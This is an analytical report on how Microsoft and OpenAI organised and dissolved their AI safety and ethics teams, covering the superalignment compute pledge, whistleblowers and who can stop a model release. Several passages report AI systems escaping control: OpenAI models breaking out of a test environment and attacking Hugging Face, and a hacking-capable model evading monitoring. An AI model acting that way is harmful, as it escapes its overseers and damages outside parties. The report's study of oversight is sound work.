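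The case of Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineering manager who spent months testing image generators, was an early test of the new arrangement. In December 2023 he found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's latest image model. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to take it to OpenAI. He did, but got no response, according to Neowin's *A Microsoft AI engineer claims he found security guardrail issues*. He then published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. A manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete the letter, and he "reluctantly did".

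In late January 2024, days after explicit fake images of Taylor Swift spread online, Jones wrote to Washington state's attorney general. He told officials that Microsoft had impeded his earlier attempt to warn the public, GeekWire reported. Microsoft replied that it had checked his techniques and that they did not get past the filters in its own image products.

On 6 March, Jones sent letters to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. They raised a different complaint, which Microsoft's earlier reply did not answer. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports Jones's claim that Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool that runs on DALL-E 3, added harmful content to innocent requests. For example, the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. Jones asked Microsoft to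 withdraw the tool until it was safer, and CNN reported that he also objected to the company marketing it as safe for children.

Jones told O'Brien that the "core issue" was OpenAI's model. But he added that people who made images through ChatGPT did not get the same harmful results, because ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If he was right, Microsoft could have prevented many of the images with better safeguards of its own. Montgomery had said that this kind of work would move into the product teams.

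Microsoft thanked Jones for his testing and said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels". Two days after the letters, The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that the tool now blocked prompts such as "pro choice" and "four twenty" and refused to show children as assassins with assault rifles. It could still produce violent car crashes. According to Neowin, Microsoft described the changes as part of its continuous monitoring. But Jones had by then spent three months raising his concerns, and the timing strongly suggests that publicity prompted the changes.

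Microsoft had its own evidence that testing improved the tool. It asked NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to try to make Designer illustrate false political stories. Of 275 images, 12% were problematic. Microsoft strengthened the filters, ran the failed prompts again and found problems in 3.6% of the new images. This is progress, but NewsGuard was trying to get bad images, and Jones's complaint was about people who got them without trying.

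The episode shows that an engineer with specific examples could not get a satisfactory response through the channels that remained. It does not prove that the old team would have caught the problem, since seven people could not test everything and Microsoft had not adopted their best-known proposals.

### What replaced the team

Microsoft has since built a much more formal system. The table matches the team's main tasks with their nearest equivalents in Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) and *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

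| What the team did | Nearest later equivalent |
|---|---|
| Showed designers how to apply the principles | Champions in product groups, and engineers who turn each policy into tools and technical instructions |
| Made rules where none existed | A programme, started in 2025, that gives early guidance on new capabilities |
| Helped designers imagine harms | Required risk assessments, and methods for tracing how an AI agent could fail or come under attack |
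| Warned about a product before launch | Expert reviews before release |

Microsoft's pre-launch reviews seem to give reviewers more power than the ethics and society team had. In 2024 the company wrote that senior experts examined a generative product before launch and could make "recommendations or requirements". Reviewers who can require a change have some gatekeeping authority and don't have to rely on somebody choosing to act on a memo.

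Between July 2025 and June 2026 the company handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, about ten every working day, and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses. To manage the volume, employees answer a few factual questions and software directs them to the relevant requirements. This should catch familiar risks more reliably than a small team could, but it may be worse at catching a harm that the questions don't cover. The number of reviews doesn't measure how often a reviewer changed or delayed a product against its managers' wishes.

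Microsoft also says it has updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, which might help the next employee who speaks up as Shane Jones did. It is unclear how many people work on responsible AI there in 2026.

Bing Image Creator now offers MAI-Image-2, a model that Microsoft built itself. The developers named explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the key risks for this model and its predecessor. While testing the earlier model, they noticed that it could add children to a scene when the prompt didn't mention them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline". They made the filter stricter, although this also blocked some harmless pictures, so people inside a product team did accept a worse product for the sake of safety.

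That list of key risks does not include the imitation of living artists, the subject of the 2022 memo. Microsoft has dealt with related questions elsewhere, partly by consulting artists and publishers. Since 2023 it has also promised to defend business customers who are sued for copyright infringement over AI-generated material, if they used its filters and met other conditions. That promise protects customers rather than the artists the ethics and society team had wanted to protect.

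## Why did OpenAI's superalignment team not get the computing power it was promised?

OpenAI's superalignment team wanted compute, whereas Microsoft's ethics and society team mostly wanted changes to products. Because OpenAI had publicly promised a specific share of its compute, it is easier to compare what the superalignment team asked for with what it got. The team seems to have received a small fraction of what it expected, and it lasted about ten months.

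The main reason is probably that OpenAI never settled when it would provide the compute or who had to provide it, so the executives who set budgets could keep saying no. The team's only powerful leader also lost his position after four months, which seems to have made the shortage worse.

### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was also chief scientist and a board member. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

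OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) says existing methods would not be enough to align AI systems much more capable than people. Companies train chatbots partly by having people rate the answers, and people can't reliably tell good answers from bad ones when a system is much more capable than they are. The team therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that they could trust it, and then use a great deal of compute to have it work on aligning more capable systems. They would check it by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious processes inside the model. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests detected them.

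This plan depended on compute more than most research does. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team wanted to "turn compute into alignment". With more chips, for example, it could generate better AI critiques of a model's answers. The team had about 20 people, and Leike did not expect it to exceed 100 within the four years, because AI systems would do most of the additional work. A shortage of chips would therefore hurt this team roughly as much as a hiring freeze would hurt another.

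Leike said OpenAI chose 20% because it was enough to show that the company was serious while leaving enough compute to keep training leading models. He thought the commitment might exceed all other investments in alignment combined.

### What 20% could mean

OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. According to Leike, "secured to date" meant everything the company could already use plus everything it had ordered. The promised amount therefore would not grow as OpenAI ordered more chips.

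The timing was much less clear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation, quotes a source who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, where one unit is the work a fixed number of chips can do in a year. The pledge is then 20 units. Suppose the company's total compute then doubles every year, from 100 to 200, 400 and 800 units. The table shows what share of the total the team would get under three schedules.

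| Year | Total compute | 5 units a year | 20 units a year | 1, 1, 1 and 17 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 2 | 200 | 2.5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 1.25% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 1.3% |

A team that gets 20 units a year for four years ends up with 80 units, four times as much as under either of the other schedules. The team would get 80 units if OpenAI was promising a fifth of its chips, which the team could keep using each year, but only 20 if OpenAI was promising a fifth of a fixed quantity of processing.

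Even 20 units a year would be only 2.5% of the total by the fourth year because the company is growing so fast. Keeping to even the most generous of these schedules would have disappointed anyone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power for four years.

The schedule of 1, 1, 1 and 17 units shows the weakness of a promise without dates. OpenAI could give the team 1% of its compute for a year and still claim to be on course. Nobody could prove otherwise until the fourth year, so the team would have nothing to enforce before then. OpenAI also named two people to lead the research but did not publicly name an executive who had to deliver the chips, so nobody would clearly have failed at their job if the chips didn't arrive.

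A slow start was reasonable. OpenAI could not hand over chips it had ordered but not received, and Leike told Filan that his team still had a lot of work to do to figure out how to use the compute wisely. He even thought the team might need much less than 20%. But these reasons don't explain why OpenAI would refuse compute the team did ask for.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never got close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's share came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, so the team had to compete for it again each time.

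Between these budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute (extra capacity for new projects). Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely rejected the superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. It is unclear whether Sam Altman, the chief executive, took part. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's questions.

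The six sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares from former employees who criticised it. Some sources may have had a grievance, but Leike made the same complaint about compute under his own name.

In 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported a more exact figure in a New Yorker article about Altman. *OpenAI #16*, a post in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, quotes their findings. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on the oldest cluster "with the worst chips", so the percentage may overstate the team's share of computing power. The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

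If these figures are right, the team got less than 5% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute in its first year, far short of 20%. Even if OpenAI's total had doubled by then, 1% to 2% of the new total would be only 2% to 4% of the old one. This is consistent with the promise only if OpenAI planned to provide most of the compute later.

Such a schedule could have made sense, since the team would have needed the most compute once it had automated researchers to run. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have told the team that this was the plan. When Leike complained to Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that it wasn't the plan. If the account is accurate, at least one of the executives who decided on the team's requests did not think OpenAI still had to fulfil the pledge.

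OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company of betraying its nonprofit mission, went to trial in 2026 and could have revealed OpenAI's own figures for the team's compute. None seem to have come out, and the testimony that reporters described was largely about whether Altman and Musk could be trusted. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI's quarterly budgets from July 2023 to May 2024, with a list of the requests it refused, would settle most of the dispute.

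### How the team lost its sponsor

Sutskever was a much stronger sponsor than Samy Bengio had been at Google. Bengio could not overrule the vice president above him, whereas Sutskever had co-founded OpenAI and had a vote on who ran it, which he used in November 2023 to help remove Altman.

OpenAI's board had unusual powers. Salib (2024) explains in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that a nonprofit controlled the company and that most of the nonprofit's directors had no financial stake in it. Their main duty was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people, would be safe. They could dismiss the chief executive, which on paper is a stronger power than blocking a product.

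Sutskever testified at Musk's trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman for the board (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Helen Toner, another director, testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, and mentioned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

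The directors had some reason to doubt that they were hearing about safety problems. In the New Yorker's account, which Mowshowitz quotes, a director learned from an employee that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT in India without finishing a mandatory safety review. Altman had not mentioned this in many hours of briefing the board. Sutskever thought that Altman's behaviour made it harder to build AGI safely. Still, compute for the superalignment team doesn't seem to have been one of the board's reasons for firing Altman, and describing the crisis as a vote on safety would oversimplify it.

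The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November and refused to explain its reasons in detail. Techyes' *Sam altman returns ceo open ai* (2023) recounts that employees threatened to follow him and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever then changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. He testified in 2026 that he did so to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

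By the following Wednesday, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, as two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, later pointed out in a letter to him. Sutskever was one of the three. In a message that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever no ill will and that they were discussing how Sutskever could continue his work.

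The board had the right to decide who ran OpenAI, but that right would have meant little if most employees had moved to Microsoft, because very few people would have been left to build anything. At Google, thousands of employees had signed a petition supporting Timnit Gebru, but they had not committed to leaving. OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together in support of the chief executive, and the threat was credible because they had somewhere to go. The board probably made the threat more likely by giving so little explanation, which left employees who might have shared its concerns with almost nothing to judge them by.

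Sutskever never returned to work. Some reports said he kept leading the superalignment team remotely, but Kahn's sources denied this and said he had no access to its work after Thanksgiving. They also said he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its compute. Leike still ran the team, but he had to ask executives senior to him for chips.

Five of the six sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis. The sixth disagreed with this emphasis and said the team had trouble getting compute from the start. Both accounts can be true, and Murati's reported remark that the pledge had never been realistic supports the sixth source. If the team was already far short of its share while Sutskever was on the board, his loss of power can't be the main explanation for the shortage, though it would explain why the team had so little chance of getting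 more compute afterwards.

Altman apparently still found the team's approval useful. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal revealed his plan to raise trillions of dollars for a chip venture, and he told staff that safety teams had been "looped in". According to the New Yorker, Leike messaged him, urging him not to suggest falsely that the teams had approved it.

### The end of the team

Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving. Fortune (2024) reported that he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he endorsed Altman, Brockman and Murati. Six months earlier, he had voted to fire Altman after collecting evidence against him for a year. He may have changed his mind, but he may also have wanted to leave on good terms, so his farewell is poor evidence that he had no worries about safety.

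Leike was far more direct in the posts he published on 17 May, which Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

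Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes Jan Leike's complaint that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for several months. He said it was sometimes "struggling for compute", which made its research harder and harder to finish. He wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. The passages Axios quotes do not mention the 20% pledge.

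OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. It had already fired team member Leopold Aschenbrenner that spring. Like Microsoft, OpenAI presented the dissolution as a form of integration, saying it was spreading the team's work across its other groups. In July 2023 Leike had told Filan that if the team failed to reach its goal within four years, "we have to tell the public". OpenAI closed the team with more than three of those years left.

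Altman and Brockman replied to Leike the next day in a statement that Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces in full. They thanked him and listed OpenAI's past safety work, such as preparing GPT-4 for release and adopting its Preparedness Framework. They accepted that future models would need more safety work and said it would be fine if this delayed a release. They also promised to keep doing safety research "targeting different timescales".

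Their reply didn't mention compute or the pledge, although the lack of compute was Leike's most specific complaint. Kahn understood them to be moving OpenAI away from theoretical work on more powerful models and towards testing the models it was building. There is a reasonable case for that change, since researchers who test an existing model find out sooner whether their methods work, and Leike himself had said that his team should judge its techniques partly by whether they helped to align GPT-5. But a reason to change the team's research doesn't explain why OpenAI had left the team short of compute while still calling the work critical.

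The team did publish research in December 2023, when it released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and the experiments were a way to study that problem with existing models. Leike had described an early version of the work to Filan. Researchers sorted the questions in a dataset into easy ones, which a small model could answer correctly, and harder ones, then looked for ways to make a large model more accurate on all of them. If a model can learn from supervision on easy tasks and still behave as people intend on hard ones, people may not need to check everything it does.

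So the team could do useful work with the compute it had. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, but the specific experiments it had to give up aren't public.

### How OpenAI later described the pledge

In a 2024 letter, five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage would be. NDTV reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would uphold the promise over multiple years. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

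OpenAI's 2023 announcement partly supports him. In its opening lines, OpenAI described a new team and promised the compute "to this effort", which most readers would take to mean the team. But in the fuller passage, OpenAI promised the compute for work on aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. So the company had not clearly promised all the compute to Sutskever and Leike's group.

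But "safety efforts" covers much more than aligning superintelligence. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was in addition to its existing work on making products like ChatGPT safer. Leike told Filan that more than a hundred people, and perhaps hundreds, were probably already working on aligning the company's current models. If OpenAI counts the compute they use towards the 20%, it could keep Altman's version of the promise without giving any more compute to research on superintelligence.

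OpenAI does not appear to have published how much compute it has counted towards the pledge, or which projects used it. The four years end in July 2027, so the company could still keep its promise in the most literal sense. That would probably be fairly easy, since a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 must be a much smaller share of what it has now.

### Why OpenAI didn't deliver

Salib, a law professor, wrote a few days after the resignations that there were only two plausible explanations. Either OpenAI had stopped taking safety seriously, or the people who left were deluded and the company's warnings about dangerous AI had been a kind of performance. He considered whether the team's work had become unnecessary, but pointed out that Sutskever and Leike had little reason to invent a danger to protect their careers, since they could easily have moved to well-paid work on making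 AI more capable.

That is a good argument against the idea that OpenAI had closed an obsolete department. But Salib's two explanations leave out a more ordinary one, which is that an executive can believe superintelligence is dangerous and still give this quarter's chips to the next product. Customers and investors notice a late product within weeks, while the harm from late alignment research may not appear for years, or may never appear if superintelligence takes longer than expected. Each refusal can look sensible on its own, even if after a year the team has received almost none of the computing power it was promised.

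The executives could also argue that products pay for the chips. According to Piedmont Exedra, a lawyer at Musk's trial made a related point when cross-examining Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee. The lawyer asked whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. The need to pay for chips is a fair reason to give products most of the compute, but a weaker reason to give the team only 1% or 2%. OpenAI knew it had products to run when it made the pledge, and Leike said it had picked 20% with the needs of its main models in mind.

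Leike had expected commercial pressure to come at a later stage. He described to Filan a scenario in which a company had a model that was probably safe, each week of further testing cost a billion dollars in lost revenue, and the experts kept asking for one more week. His own team seems to have faced that pressure much earlier, when executives were deciding which experiments could run.

OpenAI may also have had less to gain from the promise by the time it had to keep it. According to the New Yorker, Altman talked in the spring of 2023 about endowing a prize for alignment research, then argued for a team inside the company instead. Leike told the magazine that the new team was "a pretty effective retention tool". Once researchers had stayed, OpenAI already had much of the benefit, and the compute could have cost it more than a billion dollars. This doesn't show that Altman meant to break the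 promise, since he could have sincerely wanted the research and announced a round number without asking how it would affect other teams.

Leike first complained to Murati, without success. His departure made the shortage public and within weeks led to questions from the Senate. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, so a decision to provide the compute would have come too late.

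## Is safety work weaker once it is merged into other teams?

When OpenAI closed the superalignment team in May 2024, it said other groups would carry on the work, much as Microsoft had said about its ethics and society team. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since, and most of those affected seem to have kept their jobs. The effect on safety work depends on whether they could still do the same work and whether anyone had to listen to them.

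Whether merging teams weakens safety work seems to depend on the type of work. Some policy research no longer had a place at OpenAI, but testing for severe risks continued. About a week after OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team responsible for that testing, the company announced a test result that required it to slow down one of its models.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could cope with AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, had been at OpenAI for more than six years and advised its executives and board. His teams had started OpenAI's programme for having outsiders attack its models to find flaws, and so had shaped how the company released products. In October 2024 he announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was splitting up the team.

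Brundage writes in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he left because he lacked time for research he thought important and because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". He also wanted to be less biased about the industry and to have others see him as independent. He felt that he had done much of what he set out to do, since he had already told the executives and the board what OpenAI lacked.

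Brundage did not complain that OpenAI's executives had ignored him. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, takes a more suspicious view. It relays the argument that Brundage would surely have had more advice to give, so he must have seen that the executives weren't listening. That is possible, but it is a guess, and his wish for independence would make sense even if they were listening. The newsletter points out that harsh criticism might have discouraged other safety-minded people from joining OpenAI, so his politeness doesn't prove that he was content. The publishing limits are the clearest sign of friction, although he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped to write the company's policy.

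OpenAI broke up its readiness team at a time when, according to Brundage, neither the company nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

The team's economists moved under OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, which looks like a reasonable place for them. OpenAI spread the other staff among existing teams, and Brundage arranged to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. The claim that the work had simply moved was wrong in the case of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on whether AI systems could have experiences. She resigned soon afterwards, telling colleagues that she couldn't see a place to continue that kind of work at OpenAI.

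Mission Alignment didn't last long either, closing after about 16 months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist". He left the company in July. Any project that Brundage had handed over therefore needed another new team, and OpenAI does not appear to have said what became of those projects.

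Despite the name, this team did different work from superalignment. According to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*, the team told employees and the public about OpenAI's mission and checked that the company's internal operations were consistent with it. That kind of check is hard to merge into other teams, because an employee on a product team can make that product safer but is badly placed to judge whether the whole company is keeping its promises.

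### The merger of safety and research in 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. Wired's Maxwell Zeff reported that OpenAI had just reorganised its safety teams to report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment and a vice president of research, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

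Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, explained the change in a memo to staff, saying that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and releasing them after shorter cycles, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product, and launch decisions".

This is a sensible reason, because if a company has only a few weeks between training a model and releasing it, testers who first see the model at the end can't fix much. But shorter cycles also put more pressure on anyone who wants a delay. Glaese came from alignment, so she already knew about safety, but she is now responsible for both research and safety. A dispute between them that might once have gone to a more senior executive could end with her.

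Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* notes that there is no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster. The company may still be working out where in the process the checks belong. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years. Staff whose managers keep changing have to win the same arguments again with each new manager.

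Other senior people left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who stayed less than a year. These departures don't show that anyone overruled them. But such departures matter more once safety work is merged into other teams, because a separate team can keep to its priorities after its leader leaves, while dispersed staff depend on a few senior allies.

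### Does OpenAI still have a preparedness team?

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denies this, but the newspaper did not withdraw its report. A spokesperson told Constantin, who had repeated the report, that OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

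Both sides agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, so the dispute depends on what counts as a team. OpenAI has one if a team is a group of people doing related work under one executive. But if a team needs its own leader with no other job, OpenAI's reply doesn't show that it has one, since Jain is in charge of safety as a whole. An internal staff list could settle this, but it would be more useful to know who combines the results.

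Combining the evidence used to be one of the team's main tasks. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, made the team responsible for testing models, forecasting risks, and bringing the evidence together in regular reports to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards. Jain could do this now, since all three research leaders report to her, but she would have to fit it in with her other duties.

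The change to preparedness looked badly timed because it came a few weeks after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin thought the timing was the most important part, but it is weak evidence of a motive. OpenAI had already merged safety with research by 10 July, so the change to preparedness may have been another step in the same plan. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it offered shares to the public.

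### Who can stop a release?

OpenAI seems to have changed who gathers the evidence but not who makes the decisions. The table compares the published arrangements with what OpenAI and the *Financial Times* described in August.

| Task | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for severe risks | Preparedness team | Separate leaders for each subject |
| Combine the results | Preparedness team | Unclear, possibly Jain |
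| Recommend safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Apparently the same |
| Approve or reject the recommendations | OpenAI's leadership | Apparently the same |
| Oversee decisions and delay a release if necessary | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Apparently the same |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) states that the Safety Advisory Group only advises and that the company's leadership can reject its recommendations. The board's committee has more power, at least on paper. OpenAI stated in its *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

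OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 adds a written test, under which OpenAI will not release a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents why, and what could make that reasoning fail. Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform this documentation "as available and appropriate", which seems to leave room for approving a model without some of them.

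The board's committee and the Safety Advisory Group apparently still oversaw safety in October 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their letter about their dismissal to both bodies, among others, because of that role.

The preparedness team does not seem to have had a veto, so dividing its work did not take one away. The greater danger is that the people who can stop a release may hear less about problems. Directors don't test models themselves, so a board committee can act only on problems that someone reports to it. If results reach directors through executives who are also responsible for research, those executives could present a serious doubt as a minor one.

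A mandatory review also fails if a company can release a model without it. At Musk's trial in May 2026, Campbell testified about a deployment of GPT-4 in India that came before OpenAI's internal safety review. This seems to be the Microsoft release that Altman had not mentioned to the board. A lawyer cross-examining her raised OpenAI's need for compute, which helps explain why it needed a partner like Microsoft but not why the release came before the review.

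The release happened before the board fired Altman in November 2023, when OpenAI had not yet broken up any of the teams discussed here. Having separate safety teams didn't prevent it. A rule that Microsoft's engineers could not get the model until the reviewers had approved it would probably have done more to prevent the release.

### The case for integration

For some risks, a check just before release comes too late. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model with advanced hacking skills could cause harm by itself while the company was still developing it. The models that attacked Hugging Face did so during testing. To prevent an accident like that, somebody has to think about safety when engineers decide what a model in training can connect to. Even a fully independent reviewer can't do this if she waits for the finished product.

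Safety staff who work with the developers should also understand the model better. OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in one round of testing as a minimum, because better tools or prompting methods may bring out more. The researchers who build those tools are likely to know about them first. An outsider who tests the model without them might mistakenly report that it is harmless.

Merging safety work into other teams also gives engineers a reason to avoid creating problems, because their own team has to answer for them. When safety belongs to a separate department, they can leave problems for that department to find. But merging has this effect only if a particular person is responsible for safety. OpenAI's promise of compute for superalignment went wrong partly because no named executive had to deliver it, and making everyone responsible for safety can fail in the same way.

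Brundage's own reasons for leaving support a limited version of this argument. He thought some policy research was better done outside the industry, but that this was less often true of safety and security work. Safety researchers need access to the models, while people studying how governments should regulate OpenAI need to be independent of the company.

### The case for separation

People who help build a model find it harder to judge it impartially. They have put months into it, their colleagues want to release it, and they know how much trouble a bad result will cause. This can affect even honest people, because most test results need interpretation. OpenAI itself describes deciding whether a model has crossed a risk threshold as a "holistic judgment". A tester who wants the model to pass may interpret an unclear result more favorably than one who doesn't care whether it passes.

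A separate team is also better placed to add up the risks. Suppose three people are each in charge of one set of safeguards, against cyberattacks, biological weapons or dangerous self-improvement. Each estimates a 5% chance that their safeguards will fail and decides that this is barely acceptable. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one set fails is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. All three could approve the model in good faith even though nobody would have accepted a 14% risk. In practice the risks are connected, which makes the calculation harder. A model that is good at hacking might use that skill to escape the monitoring that the other safeguards rely on, and it isn't obvious which of the three people should be responsible for that.

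If a research or product manager decides a tester's pay and promotion, the tester also has a personal reason not to delay that manager's launch. A separate team with its own budget and its own route to the board weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because everyone at the company wants it to do well and may own shares in it.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he argued in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's opinion deserves weight because his job gave him an unusually good view of many launches. But he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, so a separate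 team inside the same culture might have had the same trouble.

Robinson wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear power plants. That comparison supports more independence than any team at OpenAI has had. In the United States, a nuclear plant needs a licence from a federal regulator, which keeps its own inspectors at the site and can order the plant to shut down. The operator can't reorganise the inspectors or set their pay. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and more senior ones can reject its advice. The comparison has limits, since nuclear inspectors can draw on decades of experience with a fairly stable technology, while AI testers often have to invent the test. Independence would help them much less without close access to the people building the model.

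The two arrangements can be combined. Some safety researchers could work with developers from the start of training while a smaller group, outside the research organisation, checks their conclusions and assesses the combined risk. The old preparedness team could have been that smaller group. Having such a group would duplicate some work and slow down some launches, though slowing launches is partly its purpose.

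### Signs that integrated work still has force

The best sign that safety work still has influence would be a decision that changed after someone challenged it, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would count such changes. OpenAI could publish how often the Safety Advisory Group asked for stronger safeguards and how often leadership refused. A long run of approvals would be hard to interpret by itself, because it could mean that developers fixed problems early or that nobody objected.

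Dates would help tell these apart. If integration gives safety staff earlier access, they should be finding problems during training, and OpenAI should be able to show changes it made to a model months before release. If testers instead get the model a few days before launch and that window keeps shrinking, they have joined the research organisation without getting earlier access, the main advantage of being there.

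It would also help to know who writes the combined assessment of a model's risks and whether that person can take it to the board's committee without Glaese's permission. The committee would be better informed if it sometimes heard from the testers directly. Another sign is how the company treats people who object. If a tester delays a launch and is still at the company a year later, perhaps in a better job, colleagues can see that they could do the same.

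One good sign already is how OpenAI handled tests of its unreleased model Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a conclusion the company had reached the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI requires safeguards at that level even while a model is still in development, so the finding affected its own research as well as its customers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the finding led to a pause in some training. OpenAI acted because testers couldn't show that Astra was safe, and did not require them to prove it was dangerous.

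This happened about a week after the preparedness team reportedly ended, so dividing the work had not stopped OpenAI from reaching an expensive conclusion. But the testers were probably using methods that the team had developed, and everyone at the company had just seen from the attack on Hugging Face what such a model could do. A similar finding in a year without such an attack, from people who had never worked in a separate preparedness team, would be much stronger evidence that integration works.

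## When researchers are fired over confidential information, can outsiders tell discipline from retaliation?

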